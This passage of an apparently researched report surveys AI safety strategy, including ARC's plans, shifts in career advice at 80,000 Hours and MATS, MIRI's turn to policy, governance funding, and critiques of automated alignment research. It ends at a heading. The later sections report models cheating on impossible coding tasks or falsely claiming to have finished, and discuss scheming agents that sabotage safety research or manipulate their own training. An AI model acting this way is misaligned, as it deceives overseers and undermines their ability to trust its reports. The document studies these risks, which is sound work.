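The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does mainly conceptual work, with most of its effort going into one idea. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano explains why he came back to lead it in 2026. He puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. People might then have only months or years to find another approach, with emergencies taking up most of their attention. AI systems would speed up many things by then, but their conceptual research might still be "slop" that looks good only at first glance. He concludes that people should do as much of the thinking as possible in advance.

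ARC wants to explain a neural network well enough to predict its behaviour without running it. At present, to find out how often a model solves a certain kind of maths problem, researchers have to give it the problems and count its correct answers. With a good explanation of the model's internal calculations, they could work out the rate, and perhaps also predict that the model will stop telling the truth once it no longer believes it is in training. No person could explain trillions of parameters by hand, so ARC hopes that an automatic search, like the one that trains the network, can also find the explanations. Christiano thinks the chance that this is feasible is below 50%.

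Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Resolution doesn't publish such odds, but his figure illustrates what it might gain from several projects. If six independent projects each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47 per cent. But Resolution's projects all depend to some extent on agents doing good theoretical research. If agents can't do this, most of the projects could fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be much closer to 10 per cent.

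ARC's researchers also use AI extensively already, and ARC has advertised for an automation lead to build better tools and secure access to models and computation. In a later series of lectures, Christiano predicted much faster progress in AI within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it already has mathematics (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). That would help with ARC's technical work, but perhaps not with its choice of ideas. People can still speed up this kind of research without agents. One ARC researcher wrote on ARC's website that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022.

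A new team at Resolution takes a third approach, which relies mainly on human expertise. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he and four other experienced theorists had joined to develop new theory about how minds work. They study basic questions, such as what a concept is and when one agent should trust another. These questions are far from ready to be automated because nobody has found the right definitions yet. The team joined partly to try using AI to speed up its research, but Gillen isn't sure how much it will help. He also worried that work on automation might make AI more capable in general, though he expects Resolution to avoid that and focus on using existing systems well.

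Gillen thinks his team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. The new team therefore adds to Resolution's portfolio both questions that the companies neglect and research that would be useful mainly if AI progress slows down.

By December 2026, Resolution had grown quickly and changed its mix of researchers, but it doesn't appear to have published any evidence that agents were speeding up its theoretical work. If ARC's own approach doesn't work, ARC may find out sooner, since Christiano thought in August that there was a good chance of learning this within six to twelve months.

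## How career advisers and training programmes changed their advice

Between 2023 and 2026, the main career adviser and training programmes in AI safety changed a great deal, mostly because they expected powerful AI soon and saw that organisations were short of managers. Advice based explicitly on the automation of research is more recent. The advice is that newcomers should learn to choose projects and judge results, because agents will soon run most experiments. Employers, however, still mainly want people who can run experiments quickly.

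### 80,000 Hours from 2023 to 2026

*AI safety technical research*, a 2023 career guide from 80,000 Hours, describes two kinds of role. Research leads propose projects and set direction, which requires research taste, the judgement to choose good questions and experiments. Contributors carry out the research, and on experimental projects they have to be very good programmers. According to the guide, lead roles probably do more good, but a person's fit for the role matters more. It advises newcomers to learn programming and machine learning, replicate published papers and perhaps work as a software engineer first.

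By August 2026 the guide had newer podcast links, but its advice seems to have changed little. It still opened with the words 80,000 Hours had used when the guide was new and included a salary figure from 2020. It had no advice on which skills to learn if agents take over part of the research, although Kirgis and colleagues had found in July that agents could do all the engineering on two research projects.

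In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, people can still influence it before laws and norms settle, and 80,000 Hours could help more people do so. The organisation planned to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and it called the decision a bet that might not pay off.

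This was a response to short timelines, since all three reasons would hold even if only people could do alignment research. 80,000 Hours has since lengthened its forecast slightly. In March 2025 it wrote of AGI "by 2030", but early in 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

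80,000 Hours' fullest advice on automation comes from a May 2026 interview with its co-founder Benjamin Todd, who had just published a career book. According to *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Todd expects automation to raise the value of skills that AI can't fully replace, such as managing people and making decisions in messy situations. He expects the same of skills that make AI more useful, such as reviewing the code it writes. He also favours work that society could use far more of, like healthcare, and work that people value because a person does it.

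He uses radiologists as an example of partial automation. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI might make them 20 or 30 per cent more productive. By Amdahl's law, that corresponds to reading images two to three times as fast. A hospital may then want more radiologists, at least until AI can do the rest of the job. By the same reasoning, partial automation could make junior alignment researchers more valuable for a while, but employers in the field expect something different.

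### What employers told MATS

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It reports that organisations expect to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. They expect research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. Senior engineers already got much more out of coding agents than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite.

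MATS calls researchers who run experiments quickly within an established agenda "Iterators", and those who create new agendas "Connectors". Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Someone who starts the fellowship in January 2027 and gets a 12-month extension will be looking for a job in spring 2028, when those two years are over.

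The forecast summarises impressions from a small number of interviews. MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in its similar 2024 report had held up. Connectors could also become more valuable without many jobs appearing for them. MATS noted that most organisations start with one person's new agenda, which everyone else works on.

Employers also want independent people for an older reason, a shortage of senior researchers to supervise juniors. MATS thinks automation makes this shortage worse. Hiring managers similarly told BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, that their main difficulty was finding people who care about AI risk and can lead work on their own (*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*).

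### Larger cohorts and new tracks

MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort up to then, and in the autumn MATS moved to three cohorts a year. It has trained more than 630 researchers and says that 75 per cent of those from before 2026 work in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 across all programmes, roughly seven or eight times as many as 80,000 Hours thought were working on technical safety in 2022.

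In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to start or manage organisations. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, the field has more promising ideas than managers to pursue them, and more money than it can use well. Another stream, described in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, trains junior grantmakers, whom funders badly need, to investigate grants and help write calls for proposals. Fellows on the strategy track write forecasts, scenarios and policy memos, according to MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers three-month placements outside traditional research. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, fellows work on projects proposed by GovAI or partners such as UK AISI.

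AI agents are still poor at most of the work that the new tracks prepare people for, so the tracks fit well with the expected automation of alignment research. But MATS says it created the founding track because of a shortage of managers and a surplus of money, so the fit counts as a coincidence.

MATS also raised fellows' computing budget from $8,000 a month in autumn 2026 to as much as $16,000 a month on technical tracks in winter 2027, two and a half times the fellow's stipend. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic's spring agents cost, $16,000 would buy about 730 hours of agent work, or more than four hours for every hour the fellow works. Fellows may instead need most of the money for experiments they run themselves.

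### Tests of skills that agents now have

MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, that about 120 received offers, and that a language model graded the first screening test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives the scoring formula for applicants to the empirical track. Research skills count for 50 per cent, and machine-learning and software engineering together count for 28 per cent.

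Many mentors also asked for a test of research taste, in which applicants assess an imaginary research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 people took it and that some were labelled "Cheated" for misusing AI tools. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says applicants may not use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test allows it.

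The MATS coding test now better matches the skills people will need. Three earlier cohorts took a standard industry test. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by an applicant for autumn 2026, describes a test that was mostly about writing good evaluations of a language model's output, with an AI assistant the applicant found "frustratingly stupid". Models failed METR's test of evaluation design, so writing evaluations is a sensible skill to select for.

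Other parts of the training still focus on tasks that agents do well. MATS tells applicants to practise coding problems and attend technical boot camps. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a five-hour research-engineering exercise set for summer applicants to a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' guide repeats an old rule of thumb from Google DeepMind, that the company would probably interview an aspiring research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. By comparison, Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days for a whole project.

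Learning to do these tasks may still be worthwhile. Experienced engineers can tell when an agent has written poor code, and people may have to write a lot of code themselves before they can do the same. But a programme that teaches coding for this reason should also check that its fellows can find the faults in an agent's work.

### Engineering skill or research taste

MATS suggests that training people to set research agendas may do more good than training them to work on existing ones. This advice assumes that AI agents will take over running experiments within a few years but will keep choosing questions badly for some time after that. The first assumption looks fairly safe. But the agents' judgement may not lag far behind, because Anthropic found that newer Claude models were better at suggesting a next step where its researchers had gone wrong.

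Todd gives the best reason to keep learning engineering. He advises people to start from what is valuable now and then adjust for how AI will change it. He argues that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because consultants earn so much more that plumbers may take a long time to catch up. Similarly, a good programmer can get a job running experiments today, while few organisations would let a new graduate set their research agenda.

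She can still practise research taste in that job. Before each experiment, she could write down what she expects to find and whether the result would change anything, then compare her notes with her mentor's. AI companies told MATS that they still want Iterators, but increasingly ones with excellent taste.

### Technical or governance work

The 2023 guide presents technical research as a good place to start, partly because people can later move into governance, where few of their colleagues will have technical training. Later advice from 80,000 Hours puts more weight on other work. For *Survey results* (2025), it asked 38 leaders of organisations whom they found hardest to hire. They named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Several said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, might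 need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to get a job outside technical research.

The case for non-technical work rests partly on the assumption that agents will be slower to replace people who deal with other people. This holds only in part for governance, which involves a lot of memos, briefs and reports that agents can draft. Knowledge of how a government works and good relations with political opponents should keep their value longer.

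MATS found that many technically strong candidates lack this knowledge and can't get it from reading alone. It recommends placing them in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks instead of giving them policy projects to do in isolation. A good engineer who can't get such a placement may be more useful staying in technical work.

### A five-year doctorate from 2027

Suppose a student is deciding in late 2026 whether to start a doctorate the following autumn. She would finish in 2032, when AGI might already exist on 80,000 Hours' current forecast. The 2023 guide advises against giving timelines much weight, because most research leads have doctorates and she can do useful research while she studies and leave if time turns out to be short. But the guide refers to transformative AI by the end of the 2030s, which is later than the organisation now expects, and it doesn't consider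 that agents may soon do the research she is learning to do.

*How to be an AI safety research engineer* is more sceptical of long degrees. It advises doctoral students to take a research job at a laboratory if they get the chance, and says a doctorate is sometimes worth starting but not finishing.

The choice depends on the date of automation, because her work stops counting once agents can do it. As a rough calculation, suppose she takes a job instead and produces half a year's worth of research in her first year, while she is learning. She then produces one year's worth annually in years two to five, and one and a half years' worth annually after that. As a doctoral student, she produces half a year's worth annually for five years, then three years' worth annually as a research lead.

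| Research produced before automation | Automation after 3 years (2030) | Automation after 10 years (2037) |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 2.5 | 12 |
| Doctorate | 1.5 | 17.5 |

She loses one year's worth of research by doing the doctorate if automation comes early, and gains five and a half years' worth if it comes late. She should therefore take the job only if she thinks early automation is at least 85 per cent likely. But this threshold depends heavily on her prospects, and drops to about 33 per cent if she would be only twice as productive as an ordinary researcher after the doctorate.

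Research may also be worth more if automation comes early, because the world will have had less time to prepare. If it is worth five times as much then, the original threshold falls from 85 per cent to just over 50. Todd considers this argument in his interview transcript, 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd 谈论为什么我们需要更新职业规划建议*. He replies that someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore suggests that most young people plan for a date somewhat later than the earliest plausible one. By this reasoning, the student should keep building her skills as long as her ability to help grows faster, in percentage terms, than the value of that help declines.

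The option to leave makes the doctorate more attractive. If she sees after a year that automation is close and moves to a job, she produces 2.5 years' worth of research by 2030, the same as if she had never enrolled. Working for a year before deciding would also give her 2.5 if automation came early, but only 15 if it came late, because she would become a research lead a year later. This assumes that a year of doctoral study teaches her as much as a year in a job, and that she would really leave.

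Given these numbers, a student with a good supervisor and a realistic chance of leading research should start, and set a date to reconsider. The end of 2028 would be reasonable, since Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 per cent chance that AI research will be automated by then. Anthropic's agents have already come up with better ideas than researchers for reducing known failures, so the student would do better to study how to define and test failures that nobody can yet measure.

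MATS's new Residency is an option for someone whose offers are weak. It supports researchers for 6 to 24 months and doesn't require a doctorate. The next round of applications opens in March 2027.

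## The growth of governance and other non-technical work

Since 2023, some people best known for technical alignment research have turned to policy and public communication, and funders have put more money into governance. Few of them give the expected automation of alignment research as their reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, made the shift because it doubted that technical work would succeed in time. Forethought, by contrast, chooses topics partly by asking which ones later AI systems could take over. It isn't clear from published funding figures whether governance now gets a larger share of the total.

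### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI is a non-profit that started in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky then realised that greater intelligence wouldn't make an AI moral, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment. In 2017 it began a new research programme that involved a lot of engineering, and in 2020 its leaders judged that the programme had largely failed.

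MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. In its communications strategy, published in May, MIRI stated its aim more bluntly, as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development.

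MIRI gave two reasons for turning to policy work. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

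MIRI changed course because of doubts about technical work, with short timelines as a contributing reason. Expected automation plays no part in this explanation, and someone who expected AI to do alignment research well would have had less reason to turn away from technical work. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares did want to leave the problem to more capable minds, but they meant people with enhanced intelligence, perhaps copied into software.

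A member of MIRI's communications staff, commenting on a post by Roko, described a new communications team, a new Technical Governance Team and much less alignment research than before. A shortage of money doesn't seem to have forced the change, since MIRI had about two years of reserves at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024).

One objection came from Lisa Thiergart at MIRI, who thought research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to produce evidence and safety standards that regulators could use. She thought persuading government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

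Outsiders worried about the effect of MIRI's announcement on other researchers. One commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the alignment problem, too few to show it was hopeless. He pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it, so a field can look stuck until somebody finds the right concepts. Commenting on a copy of the announcement that MIRI posted elsewhere, another reader predicted that the institute would win little political influence but would discourage technical research.

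A third commenter thought MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress, even if the progress wasn't real. This concern has become more relevant since Anthropic's agents reduced ten known failures in small models, a result a policymaker could easily mistake for a solution. MIRI replied that it had other arguments too, but it believed the problem was too hard to solve in time and ought to say so.

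### Choosing topics that later AI can't take over

In January 2024 the researcher Lukas Finnveden published a list of projects outside alignment, which Forethought hosts as *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well*. The list covers governance during very fast growth, public reasoning, the rights of digital minds, and plans for cooperation or in case alignment fails.

The governance part of *Project Ideas* starts from the possibility that AI makes technology advance 30 times as fast. Finnveden suggests several rules that countries could agree on in advance, including a ban on any country starting an intelligence explosion by itself and a cap on growth at five times its 2023 rate. He also suggests a constitutional convention of 1,000 people from around the world, whose first round might last a year. At 30 times the normal speed, 30 years' worth of new technology would arrive during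 that round. The cap would reduce this to five years' worth, so the convention would work much better if countries had already agreed to slow down.

In his November 2023 *Memo on some neglected topics*, Finnveden had already considered the objection that people need not spend time on such problems if AI will soon supply cheap labour to solve them. He calls it pretty good but not decisive, because AI might become very persuasive before it becomes good at protecting people from persuasion. Even with excellent advice, governments might be unable to agree on a form of global governance within a month. People who write about a problem early can also gain credibility and shape the later debate. Leaders may feel less need to seize power if a believable plan that most people could accept already exists. And if alignment fails, there may be no trustworthy AI to ask, so people have to prepare for that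 case themselves.

The list is only partly a response to expected automation. Finnveden was mainly worried about the speed of change, and he discussed AI labour because he had to answer an objection about it. His answer still helps in choosing between the projects, because a project that meets none of the five conditions can probably wait.

Forethought made this kind of test part of the agenda it set out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse. They agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, for example, there is little point in paying people to search for more drug candidates by hand now. But they recommend preparing for problems that will arrive before AI can solve them, and for problems where the chance to act will pass early.

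One such opportunity depends on countries not knowing who will be ahead. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner would control everything. A promise to share the proceeds equally gives each country the same average share as the race does, but without the risk of ending up with nothing. Both should therefore prefer the promise today. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to make that promise.

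Will MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had moved his work to "AGI preparedness" because he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within a few years. That is a response to short timelines, whereas Forethought's choice of topics is clearly a response to expected AI labour of every kind, not only alignment research.

Forethought has since applied the test more strictly. The 2025 paper called for early action on space governance and digital minds, but *Which questions can't we punt* lists space governance and AI welfare among the areas where more of the questions can wait. The two positions are compatible, since a treaty on space may be urgent while most research on settling other star systems is not. One commenter argued that part of AI welfare is also urgent, because companies and governments may soon form bad habits in how they treat AI systems.

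### Governance grants and their share of the total

On 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance projects that it had hoped to keep open indefinitely. The foundation expected its governance grants to keep growing that year, but it wanted more of its staff to look for critical gaps and fill them. Applicants to an open call already have a project, whereas filling a gap may require staff to define one and find somebody to lead it, which takes more time per grant.

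The call covered technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law and strategic analysis. The foundation usually preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It said it was concerned that AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps within 15 years, through misuse or loss of control. The foundation didn't attribute the call or the change in staffing to the automation of research, so both count as coincidental.

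Governance grants have grown, but their share of funding may not have. Coefficient Giving expected its 2026 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building to be about six times the 2024 figure, so governance grants would have to grow about sixfold over the same period to keep their share. If they had grown from $50 million to $200 million, for example, their share of the combined total would have fallen from 23 to 17 per cent.

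There appears to be no comparable public series for governance. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* collects totals from several funders, but its author doesn't know how much went to grants that were never made public. The categories also overlap. Coefficient Giving's governance call included tests of AI models and security for their weights, which another funder could reasonably count as technical work. The available data therefore can't show whether money has moved from technical work to governance or funding for both has grown.

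In 2026 the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million. These countries supply parts of the chip industry, and they could also provide neutral inspectors for an agreement between the United States and China.

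The foundation expects that AI able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade. It argues that the resulting speed-up could shift the balance of power very quickly, so these countries have to use their influence soon. The call responds to the expected automation of AI research in general, and the same argument would hold if AI never became good at alignment research.

### Tools for forecasting, negotiation and public reasoning

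Some projects fall between technical and governance work because programmers build them for officials, negotiators or the public. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for several, including AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and verifying that countries comply with a treaty.

A negotiation tool could help when each side wants to keep information secret. Suppose each of two AI companies would pause training if the other did, one for up to three months and the other for up to six. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other could use it in bargaining or leak it to investors. Each could give its limit to an AI system that both trust, which would report only that a three-month pause is acceptable to both. Similarly, an AI inspector could examine a data centre and report only whether a banned training run was under way.

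Companies will build many such tools anyway, but Forethought thinks outsiders could bring some of them forward by months or even years. Outsiders could collect examples of good forecasts or past mistakes to train on, write tests to compare the tools, persuade those who control computing power to use more of it to develop them, or earn the trust of future users. Even a small speedup could matter if it means a good fact-checker arrives before a new kind of propaganda.

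Forethought suggested that about 30 per cent of people working to reduce existential risk should already be on projects like these, and that the share could later exceed half. Its stated reason is the large amount of AI labour that people will soon be able to direct. The estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, and 30 per cent seems high for tools that large companies may also decide to build. The case is stronger for treaty verification, which has few paying customers, than for general research assistants.

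In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid people between $25,000 and $50,000 to spend 12 weeks developing pilot projects. The foundation thought AI tools for human reasoning could be decisive in preventing an existential catastrophe. The fellowship responds to what AI could do for human decisions, and doesn't depend on AI doing alignment research. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes smaller projects of the same kind, including Hydrangea, which labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources.

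These tools can also do harm. Forethought warns that a small group could use better coordination to take power from everyone else. A system that makes promises binding would also make threats binding, and leaders might use it to make decisions irreversible before they understand them.

### Why governance may need an early start

Advocates of early governance work often say that AI can't speed up some institutional processes. Suppose a new safety law takes 24 months, six for analysis and drafting and 18 for hearings, negotiation and votes. If AI does the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the law still takes 18.6 months. If AI development has meanwhile doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, those 18.6 months bring as much progress as 37 months used to, so AI would advance further before the law passed than it would have in 24 months at the old speed.

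Forethought adds that terms of office last for years and that people need time to learn. It expected countries to reach major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a rule that governments adopt this year could still bind them when AI is far more capable.

Another argument is that people must make some decisions themselves, or at least accept them. An AI agent can draft a treaty overnight, but a parliament still has to ratify it, and voters may reject a good rule if they had no say in it. Politicians also choose advisers partly by loyalty and personal acquaintance. Forethought expects some to ignore correct advice from a superintelligent system because they dislike it or don't trust it. Someone who has spent years earning a minister's trust may be able to get that advice heard.

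Governance can also create time for automated research. In the earlier example of 500 alignment researchers, a one-year pause in AI development before AI speeds up their work adds 500 researcher-years. If the pause comes when AI makes them ten times as productive, it adds the equivalent of 5,000. The second figure assumes that the researchers can keep using the AI during the pause and can trust its work. A commenter on MIRI's announcement wrote that a later pause would likewise allow more automation of research on copying minds into software, but might come too late.

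This is a reason to prefer MIRI's off switch to an immediate halt, but only for people who think the later systems will be safe enough to use. It doesn't justify delaying the negotiations. If the fast year starts in three years and a treaty takes four years to negotiate, talks that began today would finish a year after the fast year starts.

#### Policy analysis is also being automated

People who leave alignment research because they expect AI agents to do it soon may find that agents also do much of their new work. Forethought expects this to happen in strategy research, and one commenter asked why Forethought should do any of that research itself when it could concentrate on handing it over to AI safely. The commenter suggested that doing some of the work teaches people how to automate it well, just as knowing how to do a job makes it easier to hire someone for it.

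The objection applies mainly to reports and memos. Another commenter pointed out that strategy research is almost purely intellectual, whereas other preparation, such as building a coalition or monitoring new diseases, has its own delays. Governments may also adopt AI more slowly than think tanks do. In 2025 Forethought noted that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models. It recommended changing those rules and training staff early. This would be a useful governance project too.

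#### Policy depends on technical evidence

Most of the ambitious proposals also need technical work. Finnveden's limits on growth would require countries to check that their rivals were slowing down, and he called designing such checks a big open problem. Researchers might, for example, design chips that can't be used to train AI, so that a government could restrict other chips without harming the rest of the economy. Even MIRI, which has lost hope in alignment research, still needs technical staff for its new Technical Governance Team.

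Measuring automation is another example. Forethought suggests that governments agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures something similar, but it relies on Claude's own ratings. Before relying on such a sign, a government would need independent experts with enough access to AI companies to measure automation themselves.

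## The objection that automated research will give false assurance

Most of the plans described so far assume that people can tell good automated research from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that people often won't be able to. A company could then release a dangerous system along with extensive evidence that it is safe. Some critics go further and reject relying on AI to solve alignment at all. Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks the research people can check will help them check the rest.

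### How well-meaning agents could produce a wrong verdict

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, each generation of AI agents gathers evidence that the next is safe. The research ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next generation isn't scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that a safety assessment could look convincing but contain serious mistakes that nobody has noticed. A company would face this problem even if it had somehow proved that its agents weren't scheming. The researchers set aside two other ways the plan could go wrong. The first agents could be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a solution, although people would then know that they had failed and could stop.

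The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, for which nobody can write down an exact rule. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which people's judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment research has at least two of them. One is judging how much can be learned from substitute measurements, such as a powerful system's answers on honesty tests, because researchers can't safely release the system to see whether it does harm. The other is combining all the results into one probability. Work that looks mechanical also involves smaller judgements of this kind. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

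Companies train agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose that in every 1,000 papers an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 95 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, so they find 78 and miss 22. The company then trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts until it makes only 8 obvious errors but still makes 20 subtle ones. Reviewers now find about 10 errors and miss about 18. The research looks eight times as reliable, but only a sixth fewer errors get through.

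Training could make subtle errors rarer or more common. An agent that learns to avoid obvious errors might become more careful in general. But if a persuasive wrong argument wins more approval than an admission of doubt, training could increase the number of subtle errors.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. In one example from the paper, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer who noticed could fix it in seconds. Reviewers may be unable to catch other mistakes, because agents might eventually defend a safety method with concepts that no person can follow, or produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. Agents might also start to design their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one measure would affect every study that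 uses it.

Evidence from existing models supports only part of this objection. Models do present bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. But people caught these failures, and the objection depends on how many go uncaught, which is much harder to measure. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewers saw through both of the agents' papers, but each reviewer had spent months on the same question, and few people who review automated research will know the subject that well.

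### Why more studies may not help

People can also reach a wrong verdict from studies that are individually sound and honest about their uncertainty. Suppose five studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose also that any one correct study would be enough to establish that the model is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is

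0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If the five studies share a single source of error, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance is 10 per cent. That is 10,000 times as high.

Most real cases will fall in between. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that an assumption behind all the studies is false, which would make every one of them wrong. The rest of each study's 10 per cent chance of being wrong comes from its own separate mistakes.

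| Number of studies | Chance that all are wrong, if errors are independent | Chance that all are wrong, with a 2 per cent shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Studies after the third hardly reduce the risk. A hundred studies would still leave it at 2 per cent, but someone who assumed they were independent would grow more confident with each one. Cheap AI labour makes this mistake easier, because a company can order a hundred studies almost as readily as five.

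Human scientists share assumptions too, but agents that run on the same model also share its training data and whatever habits its training rewarded. Five papers by five such agents are therefore like five papers by one researcher. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models take on personas, and that may all be wrong if the theory is wrong.

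Some connections between studies are harder to find than a shared technique. In a contrived case, three studies are each wrong half the time, and the third is wrong whenever the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them look independent, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected of independent studies. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't will fail together.

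A company could base its verdict on a few key studies, but if an agent picked them, the company would be trusting the agent's judgement about what matters. Bowkis and colleagues think it may help to draw diagrams of how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, as safety engineers in other fields do, but a diagram can only include the connections that somebody has thought of.

### Can checkable research test the rest?

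The paper considers two ways to train agents for tasks whose results people judge badly. One is to train them on similar tasks whose results people judge well, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a better one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only what results those tests give.

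The other is scalable oversight, which usually means breaking a hard question into easier ones. Some of these will still need judgement, for example about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

Irving, who co-wrote the paper, described another obstacle in his interview with 80,000 Hours. When he worked at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes ran debates in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw, and the dishonest one would reply that the opponent should then be able to point to it. Barnes had fixed several earlier problems with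 the debates, but she got stuck on this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution.

Carlsmith would use much of the automated empirical research to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Agents could run thousands of trials in which non-specialists use different debate procedures to answer questions that specialists have already settled, and researchers would see which procedures led to the right answers. Agents could also study how models trained on checkable tasks behave on tasks that are harder to check.

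Carlsmith adds that people can judge the process behind a piece of research as well as the research. A company that can't assess an agent's philosophical argument may still know a good deal about how careful the agent is in other work. He thinks such evidence can be extremely powerful if the agent isn't scheming. He is less sure how far people can get by judging the research directly with AI help. For example, helping untrained online workers evaluate new research in string theory seems hard to him.

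Bowkis and colleagues recommend very similar experiments, so both sides would spend the next year's money in much the same way. They suggest testing oversight methods on questions that are easy for specialists and hard for everyone else, and giving agents finished research projects they haven't seen. They also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

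Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith about what success would prove. A method that helps non-specialists with physics might fail on a question that no specialist can answer, and nobody could check directly whether it had. Bowkis and colleagues think people would need either a theory that predicts how training carries over to new tasks or some way to judge the real task. Carlsmith's answer seems strongest for the next generation or two of agents, because experts can still partly check their research, and weaker for each generation after that.

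#### Objections to Carlsmith's distinction

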